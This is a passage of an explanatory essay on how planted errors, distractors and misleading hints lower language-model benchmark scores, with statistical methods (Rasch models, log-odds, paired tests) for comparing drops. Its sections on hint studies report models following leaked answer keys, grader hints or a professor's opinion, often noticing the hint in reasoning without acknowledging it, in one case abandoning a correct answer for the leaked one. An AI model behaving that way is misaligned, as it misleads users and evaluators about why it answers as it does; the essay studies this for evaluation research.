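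Most of the open models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when they started from the flawed step. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 47.2% either way. Each of the 53 questions is worth 1.9 points, so these drops amount to two to six questions. In an exact paired test, a net loss of six is significant only if no question went from wrong to right (p = 0.03). With seven losses and one gain, p is 0.07. The drops are more convincing together because most models moved in the same direction. The estimate of no change for Qwen3-235B-A22B is no more precise. If four questions had changed each way, its margin of error would be about ±10 points.

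### Are the first steps really wrong?

One of the two printed examples is about an isosceles trapezoid ABCD with AB = 4. Point E is on the line CD, 2 units beyond D, and M is the midpoint of AE. A, B, C, D and M lie on a circle of radius 5, and the task is to find MD. The flawed step gives EC as CD − 2 instead of CD + 2.

That is a real error, but the problem can be solved without EC. With the centre of the circle at the origin and AB horizontal, adding the squared distances from M to D and from M to the centre cancels every term containing CD. This leaves MD² + 25 = 31, so MD = √6. The flawed step ends by suggesting coordinates, so a model could follow that suggestion without using the error.

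The other example asks for the number of ways to colour the 12 unit segments of a 2 × 2 grid red or blue so that each small square has two sides of each colour. Nothing in the printed first step is false. According to the notes, the step wrongly assumes that each square has two shared sides and two unshared ones, but this is true of every square in a 2 × 2 grid. The other criticism in the notes, that treating the segments as nodes in a graph is needlessly abstract, is a matter of taste.

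If many of the 53 steps are like these, LaBoR understates the harm a real error would do. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model corrected anything.

Liao and colleagues ran another experiment with a clearer error and a better control. They took the summary of a correct solution, removed the formal statement of the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. In the paper's example, the altered summary gives the sum of 100 and 13 as 103.

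| Model | Correct summary | Altered summary | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0% | 85.8% | 14.2 |

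Here even Qwen3-235B-A22B lost 21 points, so errors in its own reasoning can mislead it too. The correct summary nearly reveals the answer, which makes the baseline much higher than it would be if the model had to solve the problem. But the two versions differ only in the altered number, so that number must have caused the drop. LaBoR compares a flawed step with no step, so some of the drops it reports could come from having to continue unfamiliar text.

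### Choosing questions by earlier results

LaBoR uses questions chosen because models have failed them before, so its baseline accuracy is low. Even Qwen3-235B-A22B solved only 25 of the 53, which makes the drops look small in percentage points. A model that fell from 25 correct answers to 19 would lose only 11 percentage points, but that is 24% of its correct answers.

Selecting questions that models failed doesn't inflate the drop in accuracy the way selecting questions they answered correctly did in Akimitsu's restricted samples, as long as both of LaBoR's scores come from new attempts. A model that failed a question through bad luck then gets another chance at it, both with and without the flawed step.

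Luck can still affect the choice of first steps. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, however it starts. Half of its attempts will fail, but not because of their first steps. If a designer collected those steps, the model would still succeed half the time when it continued from them. Including such steps would make the average drop in accuracy smaller.

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, instead used only questions that the models could already solve. Their main comparison covers questions that all 15 open models solved in all eight attempts, so the baseline accuracy is 100%. They then interrupted each model's reasoning with some of its own reasoning about a different question, which is closer to a distractor than to a wrong step. Average accuracy fell to 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. In their example, a passage about carbon dating interrupts a model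 solving an equation, and the model gives an age in years as its final answer.

As in Akimitsu's restricted samples, choosing only questions that models had already solved can exaggerate the drop, although requiring all 15 models to solve each question should reduce this bias. The differences between models are much larger. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on the original mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but scored only 33.4% after the interruption. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the original benchmarks and scored 98.4% after the interruption. Both had a perfect baseline on the interrupted questions, so different starting points can't explain the gap.

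### Ignoring, correcting or following an error

A model can reach the right answer by correcting a planted error or by ignoring it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to tell these apart. They corrupted one step in each of a set of correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an older open model from Google, and made the model continue from there.

| Question set | Original accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
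|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model ended up with a wrong answer more often on question sets that were harder for it. The type of error seems to matter less. Errors written in words led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

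The judge model's distinction between ignoring and correcting the error is much less reliable. The share of successful continuations that it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. In the last column, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the tested model used the corrupted step. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so some of the errors may be on questions it had first got right by luck, especially in the harder sets.

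### Six ways to suggest the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see whether a model followed a hint, because the hint can name a particular wrong option. Anthropic compares such a hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended Anthropic's earlier experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond.

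For each four-option question, Young chose one of the three wrong options at random and used it in all six kinds of hint. A hint counts as having influenced a model if the model chose the suggested option with the hint and a different one without it. Each kind of hint had 498 × 12 = 5,976 runs.

| Kind of hint | What the model sees | Influenced runs | Acknowledged, when influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
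| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% |
| Grader | The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% |
| Consistency | The model's supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% |
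| Visual pattern | The suggested option moved to position A | 186 (3%) | Not measured |

Young writes that the professor's opinion is more influential than the grader hint, but the counts show the reverse. Besides their source, the hints also differ in their instructions to the model. The unethical hint includes an instruction to use the leaked answer, while the consistency hint includes a reminder to reason independently. These additions probably explain part of the large gap between the two.

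Models don't always repeat their answers, so some runs would switch even without a hint. The visual pattern adds no text, and only 3% of runs with it switched to the suggested option. That gives a rough estimate of how many would switch anyway, so random variation can explain little of the 54% that switched with the unethical hint.

A model's accuracy without hints poorly predicted how often hints influenced it. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B scored similarly without hints (86.8% and 84.6%), but the hints influenced MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6%.

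These percentages differ from accuracy drops because they include switches from one wrong option to another, which don't affect accuracy, and leave out switches from the right answer to a wrong option that the hint didn't suggest.

### Where the wrong answers go

Suppose a model answers 300 questions with four options each. It gets 240 right without hints, and its 60 errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A hint then suggests one wrong option, chosen at random for each question, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Several patterns of answers would produce the same drop:

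| Situation | Correct | Suggested option | Second wrong option | Third wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 240 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The model follows the hint | 180 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The hint disrupts its reasoning | 180 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of each | 180 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the new wrong answers all match the suggested option, the model followed the hint. If they are spread evenly across the wrong options, the hint disrupted the model's reasoning without steering it toward a particular answer.

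The increase for the suggested option, minus the average increase for the other two wrong options, is an estimate of how many answers followed the hint. In the last row, this is 40 − 10 = 30, half of the 60 new errors. The estimate is right on average only if the suggested option is no more tempting than the other wrong options, so it helps to choose the suggested option at random.

A hint can also change answers that were already wrong. If the model followed the hint on a quarter of all questions, it would still get 180 right, but 90 answers would go to the suggested option and 15 to each of the other wrong options. The model would get 60 fewer questions right, while 70 answers would have switched to the suggested option.

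Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found this kind of pull in four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages, and the models had to answer without extended reasoning. These are shares of the valid answers:

| Added sentence | Correct | Suggested wrong option | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
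| A subject expert chose the wrong option | 30.0% | 52.4% | 17.6% |
| Most people chose the wrong option | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.8% |
| The question came from an evaluation set | 49.9% | – | – |

With the expert hint, three quarters of all wrong answers were the suggested option. The other wrong options together received fewer answers than with the majority hint, so some of the answers that followed the expert hint would evidently have been wrong anyway. With the neutral sentence about the evaluation set, which serves as a control, accuracy was close to the 49.2% without any added sentence, so an extra sentence does little harm by itself.

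To exclude errors that a model already made without a hint, Ravikiran and Vohra also separately analyzed the questions it had answered correctly without one. The model switched to the suggested option in 41.1% of these cases with the expert hint and 12.5% with the majority hint. They don't report how often the neutral sentence caused the same switch, so very low rates are hard to interpret, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.3% when the hint came from another AI assistant.

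The models also varied in how much a source's stated reliability mattered. As it rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma-4-31B's switching rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while Qwen3-32B's stayed between 25% and 29%. (Following a source that is usually right can be reasonable.)

The same test works when the tempting answer is part of the problem. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) applies it to students' answers in a physics test, where errors that cluster on one option can indicate a shared misconception. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tests a system called Jev on games with a misleadingly attractive move. If Jev's errors were spread evenly, half would be on that move, but 90% were.

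The test can also be applied to questions without answer options, if the planted error leads to a predictable answer. Following the hint in the baker problem gives 4, and accepting the altered summary in Liao and colleagues' printed example gives 103. Counting those answers would be a more direct measure than MorphoBench's hint alignment score, which depends on how a judge model interprets the reasoning.

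### Noticing a hint and following it anyway

Young's acknowledgement rates measure how often a model's reasoning presented the hint as a reason for its answer, and they depend heavily on how acknowledgements are identified. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of influenced cases, but a system that first searched for telltale phrases found one in 97.3%. The models almost always mentioned the professor, so they had noticed the hint. The two methods differ on whether those mentions count as relying on it.

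Results for the same model also vary between studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a Stanford professor's opinion 59% of the time, close to Young's 62% for that kind of hint. Across all hints, Young found a rate of 75%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier for the model to notice and mention.

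A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searches the models' reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint and compares the two. It covers 10,506 influenced cases, including those with the visual pattern.

| Where the hint-related words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
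| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% doesn't show that models were hiding the hint's influence. *Lie to Me*, which supplied the data, instructed models to give their final answer as a single letter, and an answer in that form can't mention a hint. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, didn't mention one in any of its 819 final answers.

The word search can also produce false matches, because it includes ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for unrelated reasons in thousands of words of reasoning.

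In 87.8% of influenced cases, the reasoning contained hint-related words, which is the more useful result for robustness. Most of these models apparently detected the hint and followed it anyway. In the 11.8% of cases with no such words in either text, the switch to the suggested option is the only sign that the hint had an effect.

Some of the reasoning shows that the model could still work out the right answer. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A the right option. It then noted that the supposed answer key gave C and answered C, which was scored the same as a wrong answer from a model that didn't know the anatomy.

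## Comparing drops between models

An accuracy drop doesn't distinguish a model that can't solve the altered question from one that solves it but defers to a bad hint. This matters when designers use altered questions to set difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe MorphoBench as "adaptive difficulty calibration" that makes models fairly comparable. The comparison is fair only if the added information makes a question harder by the same amount for every model.

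### The Rasch model

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives "the same amount" an exact meaning. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. According to *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009), the computerised versions of two American admission tests, the GRE and the GMAT, rely on this kind of theory. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance P of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

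ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 when P is 50%, about 1.1 when P is 75%, and about −1.1 when P is 25%.

An alteration that only makes questions harder adds some amount to b and therefore lowers every model's log-odds by that amount. Here is the effect of adding 0.5 to the difficulty of a question:

| Chance before | Chance after | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
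|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 | 6% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 | 37% |

An alteration that only makes questions harder lowers every model's log-odds of answering correctly by the same amount. Models with mid-range accuracy then lose the most percentage points, and weak models lose the largest share of their correct answers, so unequal drops on either measure can come from added difficulty alone. If the log-odds fall by different amounts, the alteration is also measuring a vulnerability that some models have more than others.

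Test designers call it differential item functioning when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The classical test for it first matches the groups on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this is difficult when a benchmark is translated, because the language itself affects how well a model performs, so it is unclear what to match on. This is less of a problem for altered benchmarks, because the original questions provide a separate estimate of each model's ability.

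### MorphoBench on three scales

The table shows MorphoBench's results with misleading hints as log-odds. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 50.77% to 40.11%, which takes its log-odds from 0.03 to −0.40, a drop of 0.43.

| Model | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.66 | 21% | 0.43 |
| o3 | 8.84 | 21% | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 7.96 | 20% | 0.35 |
| Grok-4 | 6.39 | 17% | 0.28 |
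| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.63 | 19% | 0.28 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 6.39 | 13% | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.39 | 15% | 0.24 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 6.04 | 12% | 0.24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.99 | 5% | 0.08 |

Some comparisons depend on the scale. GPT-5.1 lost almost two points more than o3, but both lost 21% of their correct answers. Claude-Opus-4.6 lost more points than Qwen3-VL-32B but a much smaller share of its correct answers. On the log-odds scale, their drops are nearly equal.

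The right scale for comparing drops depends on how the alteration lowers accuracy, so reporting only one scale in effect assumes a mechanism. If the alteration makes a fixed share of the questions unanswerable, every model should have the same relative drop. If it adds a fixed amount of difficulty, every model should have the same shift in log-odds. Percentage points don't correspond to either mechanism, but they show how many more wrong answers a user would get.

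On the log-odds scale, five models from four developers shifted by 0.24 to 0.28, even though their original accuracies range from 24% to 52%. A pure change in difficulty would produce roughly this pattern. OpenAI's three models shifted more, and Gemini-2.5-Pro shifted much less.

### Which differences stand?

For an accuracy p on N questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about

1 / √(N p (1 − p)).

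For GPT-5.1's original score, the standard error is 1/√(1,307 × 0.508 × 0.492), or 0.055. For its altered score, the error is 0.056 if we cautiously count each question's two altered versions as one. If we don't pair the original and altered results, the two errors combine to 0.079, which gives a margin of ±0.15 on the shift. The margin is about ±0.16 for most other models. As with the drops in points, only Gemini-2.5-Pro's shift is smaller than its margin.

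The difference between two models' shifts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.22. GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini all differ from Gemini-2.5-Pro by more than that. The gaps between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro (0.17) and between GPT-5.1 and o3 (0.05) are within the margin.

Even the three differences that pass could have arisen by chance, because nine models make 36 pairs to compare. A joint test of whether all nine shifts are equal gives p = 0.14 with these cautious errors, so the models may all share a shift of about 0.28. Pairing each model's results by question would probably show whether the shifts differ. If a model's results on the two versions of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of each shift would halve and p would fall to about 0.002. Wang and colleagues could run the paired test on their question-level results.

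Using overall scores is also a problem because the Rasch model describes single questions, and the log-odds of an average accuracy are not the average of the log-odds. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3, and an alteration adds exactly 1 to the difficulty of every question. A model with an ability of 0 goes from 50% to 45%, an apparent shift of 0.20 in log-odds. A model with an ability of 3 goes from 75% to 63%, an apparent shift of 0.56. Judged by overall scores, the second model would look far more vulnerable, even though the alteration made every question harder by the same amount for both.

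Comparing models with similar accuracy on the original questions avoids this problem. In the Rasch model, two models with the same expected accuracy on those questions have the same ability, so their expected accuracy stays equal if the questions only become harder. o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 39.3% and 39.5% on the original questions, but 31.4% and 37.5% with misleading hints. Their drops differ by 6.0 points, with a cautious margin of ±5.2. This is the best evidence in the published scores that the hints do more than make the questions harder, though the comparison was chosen after the results were known.

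The results with obscured cues support the same conclusion. Gemini-3-Pro has the largest shift, at 0.56, while GPT-5.1's is an unremarkable 0.25. The margins of error are wider with only 476 questions, but if the two alterations were just two ways of making questions harder, there would be no reason for the models' ranking to differ between them.

### Other things that distort a comparison

#### Floors, ceilings and guessing

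Log-odds partly correct for a model near 0% having little accuracy to lose and one near 100% having little room to outscore other models, but they are very noisy at both extremes. On a 100-question test, losing two questions shifts the log-odds by 0.71 when accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, but by 0.08 when it falls from 50% to 48%. Comparing models on questions of medium difficulty for all of them avoids this problem. Designers should choose those questions using separate runs, to avoid the regression to the mean in Akimitsu's restricted samples.

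Guessing makes a drop in accuracy look smaller than the drop in what a model knows. If a model either knows the answer or guesses among four options, an observed accuracy of 40% means it knew 20% of the answers, because (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. An observed 30% means it knew about 7%. The score fell by 25% in relative terms, but what the model knew fell by 67%. Questions without answer options largely avoid the problem. Where options are necessary, the designer can add a guessing term to the Rasch model, but this works only if wrong answers are no more attractive than right ones to a model that is unsure. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored below chance on most of MorphoBench's circuit levels, and for those the formula above would give a negative amount of knowledge.

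#### Alterations built from one model's responses

If hints based on o3's reasoning work best against o3 and related models, OpenAI's three models should shift the most. Their average shift was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the other six. The gap is 0.16, with a conservative margin of error of ±0.11, so it is better supported than most of the differences between individual models. It could mean that these hints work especially well on OpenAI's models, or that those models are more easily swayed by hints in general.

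*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model as an "adversary" to filter out easy questions, then tested several models on the rest. Stronger adversaries lowered every model's accuracy, but the filtering could also distort the models' ranking and leave questions that were unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the adversary.

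A crossed design would separate the two explanations. The designer would write one set of hints from o3's responses, another from Gemini's and another from Claude's, then give every set to every model. If OpenAI's models are simply more likely to follow hints, they will lose more accuracy than the others on all three sets. If the hints are tuned to the model whose responses they were written from, each family will lose the most accuracy on its own set.

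#### Errors by the judge model

Suppose a judge model rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A true drop of 10 points then appears as 9, and every model's drop shrinks by the same proportion, so the models can still be compared. The comparison becomes misleading when the judge's error rate differs between versions of the questions. If the judge rejects 5% of correct answers to original questions but 10% of correct answers to altered ones, a model that scores 50% on both will seem to lose 2.5 points. It would be just as misleading if the judge were more lenient with one developer's style of answer. People should therefore grade a sample from every combination of model and version, and the benchmark should report the judge's error rate for each, since one overall rate could hide these differences.

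#### Variation between runs

Grok-4's log-odds shifted by 0.12 in MorphoBench's preprint and by 0.28 in the published version. With one run of each, we can't tell how much of the difference between these shifts is due to chance.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures a related kind of instability. It gives a model many harmless variants of each question, with typing errors, extra spaces or new wording, and splits the variance of the model's results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and the other comes from the model getting the same question right in one variant and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. Suppose a model always gets four of ten questions right, always gets four wrong, and gets the other two right in half of the variants. The total variance is 0.25, of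 which 0.05 comes from the two inconsistent questions, so the brittleness score is 20%.

For some models this share reached about half. A single kind of change also altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, and they acknowledge that their method counts ordinary randomness between runs as sensitivity to wording. Some of the ranking changes may also be random, especially among models with similar scores. Running the original wording several times as well would measure this randomness, and only the instability beyond that level is due to the changes in wording.

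### LogiHard

Some recent benchmarks use item response theory in their design. *RIDE* (2025) uses it to guide how it rewrites mathematics questions to make them harder, and ranks questions in pairs by difficulty to avoid errors in predicting a difficulty score for each. LogiHard uses the theory to choose questions during the test and to report each model's drop as a change in ability.

Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, start with a question that has four options and turn the options into numbered statements. The new options are logical combinations of those statements, and the model has to select every true one. For the baker problem, the statements might be that 38, 48, 4 or 26 rolls are left, numbered I to IV:

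| New option | True? |
|---|---|
| A. Only statement I is true. | Yes |
| B. Statement II or statement III is true. | No |
| C. Statement IV is false. | Yes |
| D. Statement I is false. | No |

The correct answer is now "A, C". Nothing in the problem is misleading or obscured, and the truth of each new option follows mechanically from the original answer key, so the new question is valid if the key is right. But because the correct answer has changed, a fall in accuracy isn't an accuracy drop in the sense used for MorphoBench.

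LogiHard uses a longer version of the Rasch formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The test is adaptive, so after each answer the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question expected to be most informative at that level. The test stops when the estimate's standard error falls below 0.3 or after 60 questions. Each model gets two ability estimates, one from ordinary questions and one from combined ones.

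Ability fell for all twelve models on the combined questions, by 1.90 on average. GLM-5 lost the least (1.05) and GLM-4.7 the most (3.14). Thirty graduate-level volunteers lost only 0.28, with their accuracy falling from 84.0% to 79.5%.

These figures depend on difficulty values, b, that Liu and colleagues calculated with a formula from one model's reasoning traces rather than estimating them from anyone's answers. The figures therefore only resemble the calibrated comparison that MorphoBench lacks. The model, Kimi-k2.5, is also one of the twelve they ranked. The formula depends mostly on the length of the trace. A trace ten times as long adds 1 to b, while going from the lowest to the highest score on their nine-part measure of reasoning complexity adds about 0.4.

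This matters because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If the combined questions are 1.9 harder than the formula assumes, every model will appear to lose 1.9 in ability. The test also draws its ordinary and combined questions from separate pools, so pairing can't correct for such an error. The volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats. Their small loss is good evidence that the new format isn't very hard for people, though seeing the questions twice may have helped them.

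The guessing term, c, probably exaggerates the loss as well. Liu and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of options, or about 17% for a typical question with six. But a model has to select exactly the right combination, and six options allow 63 combinations, so a blind guess succeeds less than 2% of the time. Qwen3.6-plus scored 5%, below the assumed 17%. When c is too high, some real successes are counted as luck, and the ability estimate is too low.

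An error in difficulty that is common to all models affects the differences between their losses less than the losses themselves, but the differences are imprecise. If each ability estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, the margin of error on the difference between two models' losses is about ±1.2. GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 differ by more than that, but the models in Liu and colleagues' first and second "resilience tiers" have losses from 1.05 to 1.85, so the differences among them are within the margin.

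Raw percentages are a poor substitute for ability estimates, because an adaptive test gives each model different questions. Liu and colleagues report a headline fall in accuracy of 31% to 56%, but three of the twelve models lost less than 31 points, including GPT-5.4, which lost 26. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than GLM-5, but its estimated ability fell slightly more.

The errors show fairly clearly that the combined questions test whether a model lists every correct option as well as whether it can reason about them. Accuracy was 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when two or more were. In 58.3% of responses to combined questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had recognised others in its reasoning. Partial credit for each option would help to separate failures to list options from failures of reasoning.

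### BenchMarker and the difficulty of flawed questions

Estimated difficulty can also rise because questions are badly written. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used judge models to check questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use, such as stating the question clearly and having a single best answer. It then estimated each question's difficulty from ten models' answers, so its estimates reflect actual performance, unlike LogiHard's.

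In BenchMarker, questions that broke at least two rules had an average difficulty of −0.10, compared with −0.35 for the others. The flawed questions were harder in all eleven benchmarks that contained both kinds. Misleading hints typically caused a shift of about the same size, 0.25, in MorphoBench, though the two scales aren't identical. BenchMarker also compares different questions instead of two versions of the same one, so the flaws may not have caused all of the extra difficulty. Still, flaws introduced by careless alterations could produce a drop in accuracy that looks like a valid result.

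The flaws also don't affect every model equally. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions that broke two or more rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the rankings less. Flawed questions were also slightly worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with an average discrimination of 1.27 against 1.33. These figures come from the study's table, which contradicts its text.

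The case most relevant to altered benchmarks is MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy is 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of questions flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one flagged question, about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is counted as wrong.

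The judge models make mistakes too. The best one agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions about the writing rules, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%. So BenchMarker is more useful for finding questions a person should inspect than for confirming that the rest are sound.

### What a benchmark should publish

A single file with one row per attempt can hold most of what a reader needs to interpret an accuracy curve. Each row should give the model, the original question, the type and level of alteration, the run, the final answer and the grade, with separate codes for wrong, invalid and unfinished answers. Every level, including one with no alteration, should use the same original questions, and every model should have several runs at each level.

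With that file, anyone can calculate paired margins of error, put the drops on all three scales and count how many wrong answers match a hint. They can also fit a Rasch model with an extra term for each model's vulnerability:

log-odds = θₘ − b_q − (δ + γₘ + u_q).

The part in brackets applies only to altered questions. The common increase in difficulty is δ, the extra vulnerability of model m is γₘ, and u_q allows some alterations to be harder than others. The values of γₘ average zero, and if they are all close to zero, the alteration works as a difficulty adjustment. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, the family this model belongs to, partly because such models estimate question difficulty and divide the variance among its sources. Their employer, the US standards agency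 NIST, also advises evaluators to define whether they mean accuracy on these particular questions, which has a narrower margin of error, or on all the similar questions that a designer might have written.

Some information has to come from outside the file:

- the accuracy of each model on a control version with neutral text of the same length;
- the number of altered questions that independent experts solved, rejected or disagreed about;
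- the names of the models that guided the alterations and graded the answers, with the judge's error rate for each version;
- the chance of guessing correctly, where there are answer options.

None of this requires releasing the questions. A private benchmark such as Akimitsu's could number its sixty problems and publish every grade by problem number.

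## Whether the drops show weak reasoning, shortcuts or trust in the prompt

Even a complete set of grades would not explain why a model's answers changed. The cases so far suggest five explanations, each with predictions that a designer can check.

| Explanation of the drop | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The search for a solution became too long for the model's budget | Responses get longer, more of them stop unfinished, and a larger budget shrinks the drop |
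| The original score rested on a shortcut | The drop is largest on familiar material, and the model can answer some original questions without the information they depend on |
| The model reasonably treated the hint as evidence | New wrong answers match the hint, and reliable sources sway the model more than unreliable ones |
| The altered question is no longer valid | Experts dispute or fail the same questions, and the drop disappears without them |
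| The model failed to read the changed text | Harmless changes to spelling or layout also lower accuracy |

Several of these can be true of one benchmark, or even of one wrong answer.

### A search too long for the budget

A distractor or a misleading hint may lead a model to do calculations that don't help answer the question. If the model reaches its token limit before it answers, the grader usually counts the question as wrong, so the drop in accuracy depends partly on the limit the researchers chose.

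Token limits clearly affect some tests. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. In one experiment, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a puzzle. It chose correctly in only 32% of 645 cases, but in 55% it used up its 8,192 tokens before choosing. Among the cases it finished, it was right 72% of the time. Those were probably the easier ones, so a larger limit wouldn't necessarily raise the whole score to 72%. The reasoning models may also have run out of tokens on the Bengali problems.

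Akimitsu's economics problems are the best counterexample, because the models finished almost every response and the irrelevant passage still cost 12.3 points.

A long search may also lower accuracy before it reaches any limit. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, put several unrelated competition problems into one prompt, allowed 128,000 tokens, and graded only the last problem. All five open models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first, although its text was unchanged. The three proprietary models lost less accuracy.

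Golikov and colleagues think that the model's earlier reasoning distracts it. While the open models they examined worked on the last problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and later layers went to the earlier problems. As with the attention weights in NoisyBench, this is a correlation, and some responses still reached the limit. But the experiment suggests that a distractor could lower accuracy without being convincing, just by making the model write more.

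### A score that rested on a shortcut

If a model used a shortcut to earn part of its original score, changing the problems to disable that shortcut lowers its accuracy even if the reasoning is no harder. Disabling the shortcut without changing anything else is difficult.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate reasoning from prior knowledge of a language, using 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them. A model that already knows some of the language can answer without working out the rules, so the researchers disguised the spelling by swapping letters consistently throughout each problem.

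Swapping letters at random could ruin the puzzle. In Turkish, the suffix that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word. The rule groups the vowels in pairs (e with i, o with u, ö with ü, a with ı), so a disguised version may swap whole pairs but must not split one. Experts wrote rules like this by hand for every problem and generated up to six disguised versions of each. Two medallists from the international olympiad then checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved those versions.

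The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48, achieved by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. That gap alone doesn't prove that models used shortcuts, because disguised text might be harder to work with. A second experiment, in which Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to reason out the answers, gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh from its own knowledge. The effect is real but small, and Llama 3.3 70B got only 5% of the original questions right, compared with 3% of the disguised ones.

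The gap between original and disguised problems also tended to be larger for languages with more written material, and it persisted on problems from the 2025 contest that were still unpublished when the team tested them. The models had apparently learned the languages, not just the published puzzles. Knowing a language such as Welsh counts as a shortcut here only because the puzzles are meant to test reasoning.

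#### Right answers by the wrong method

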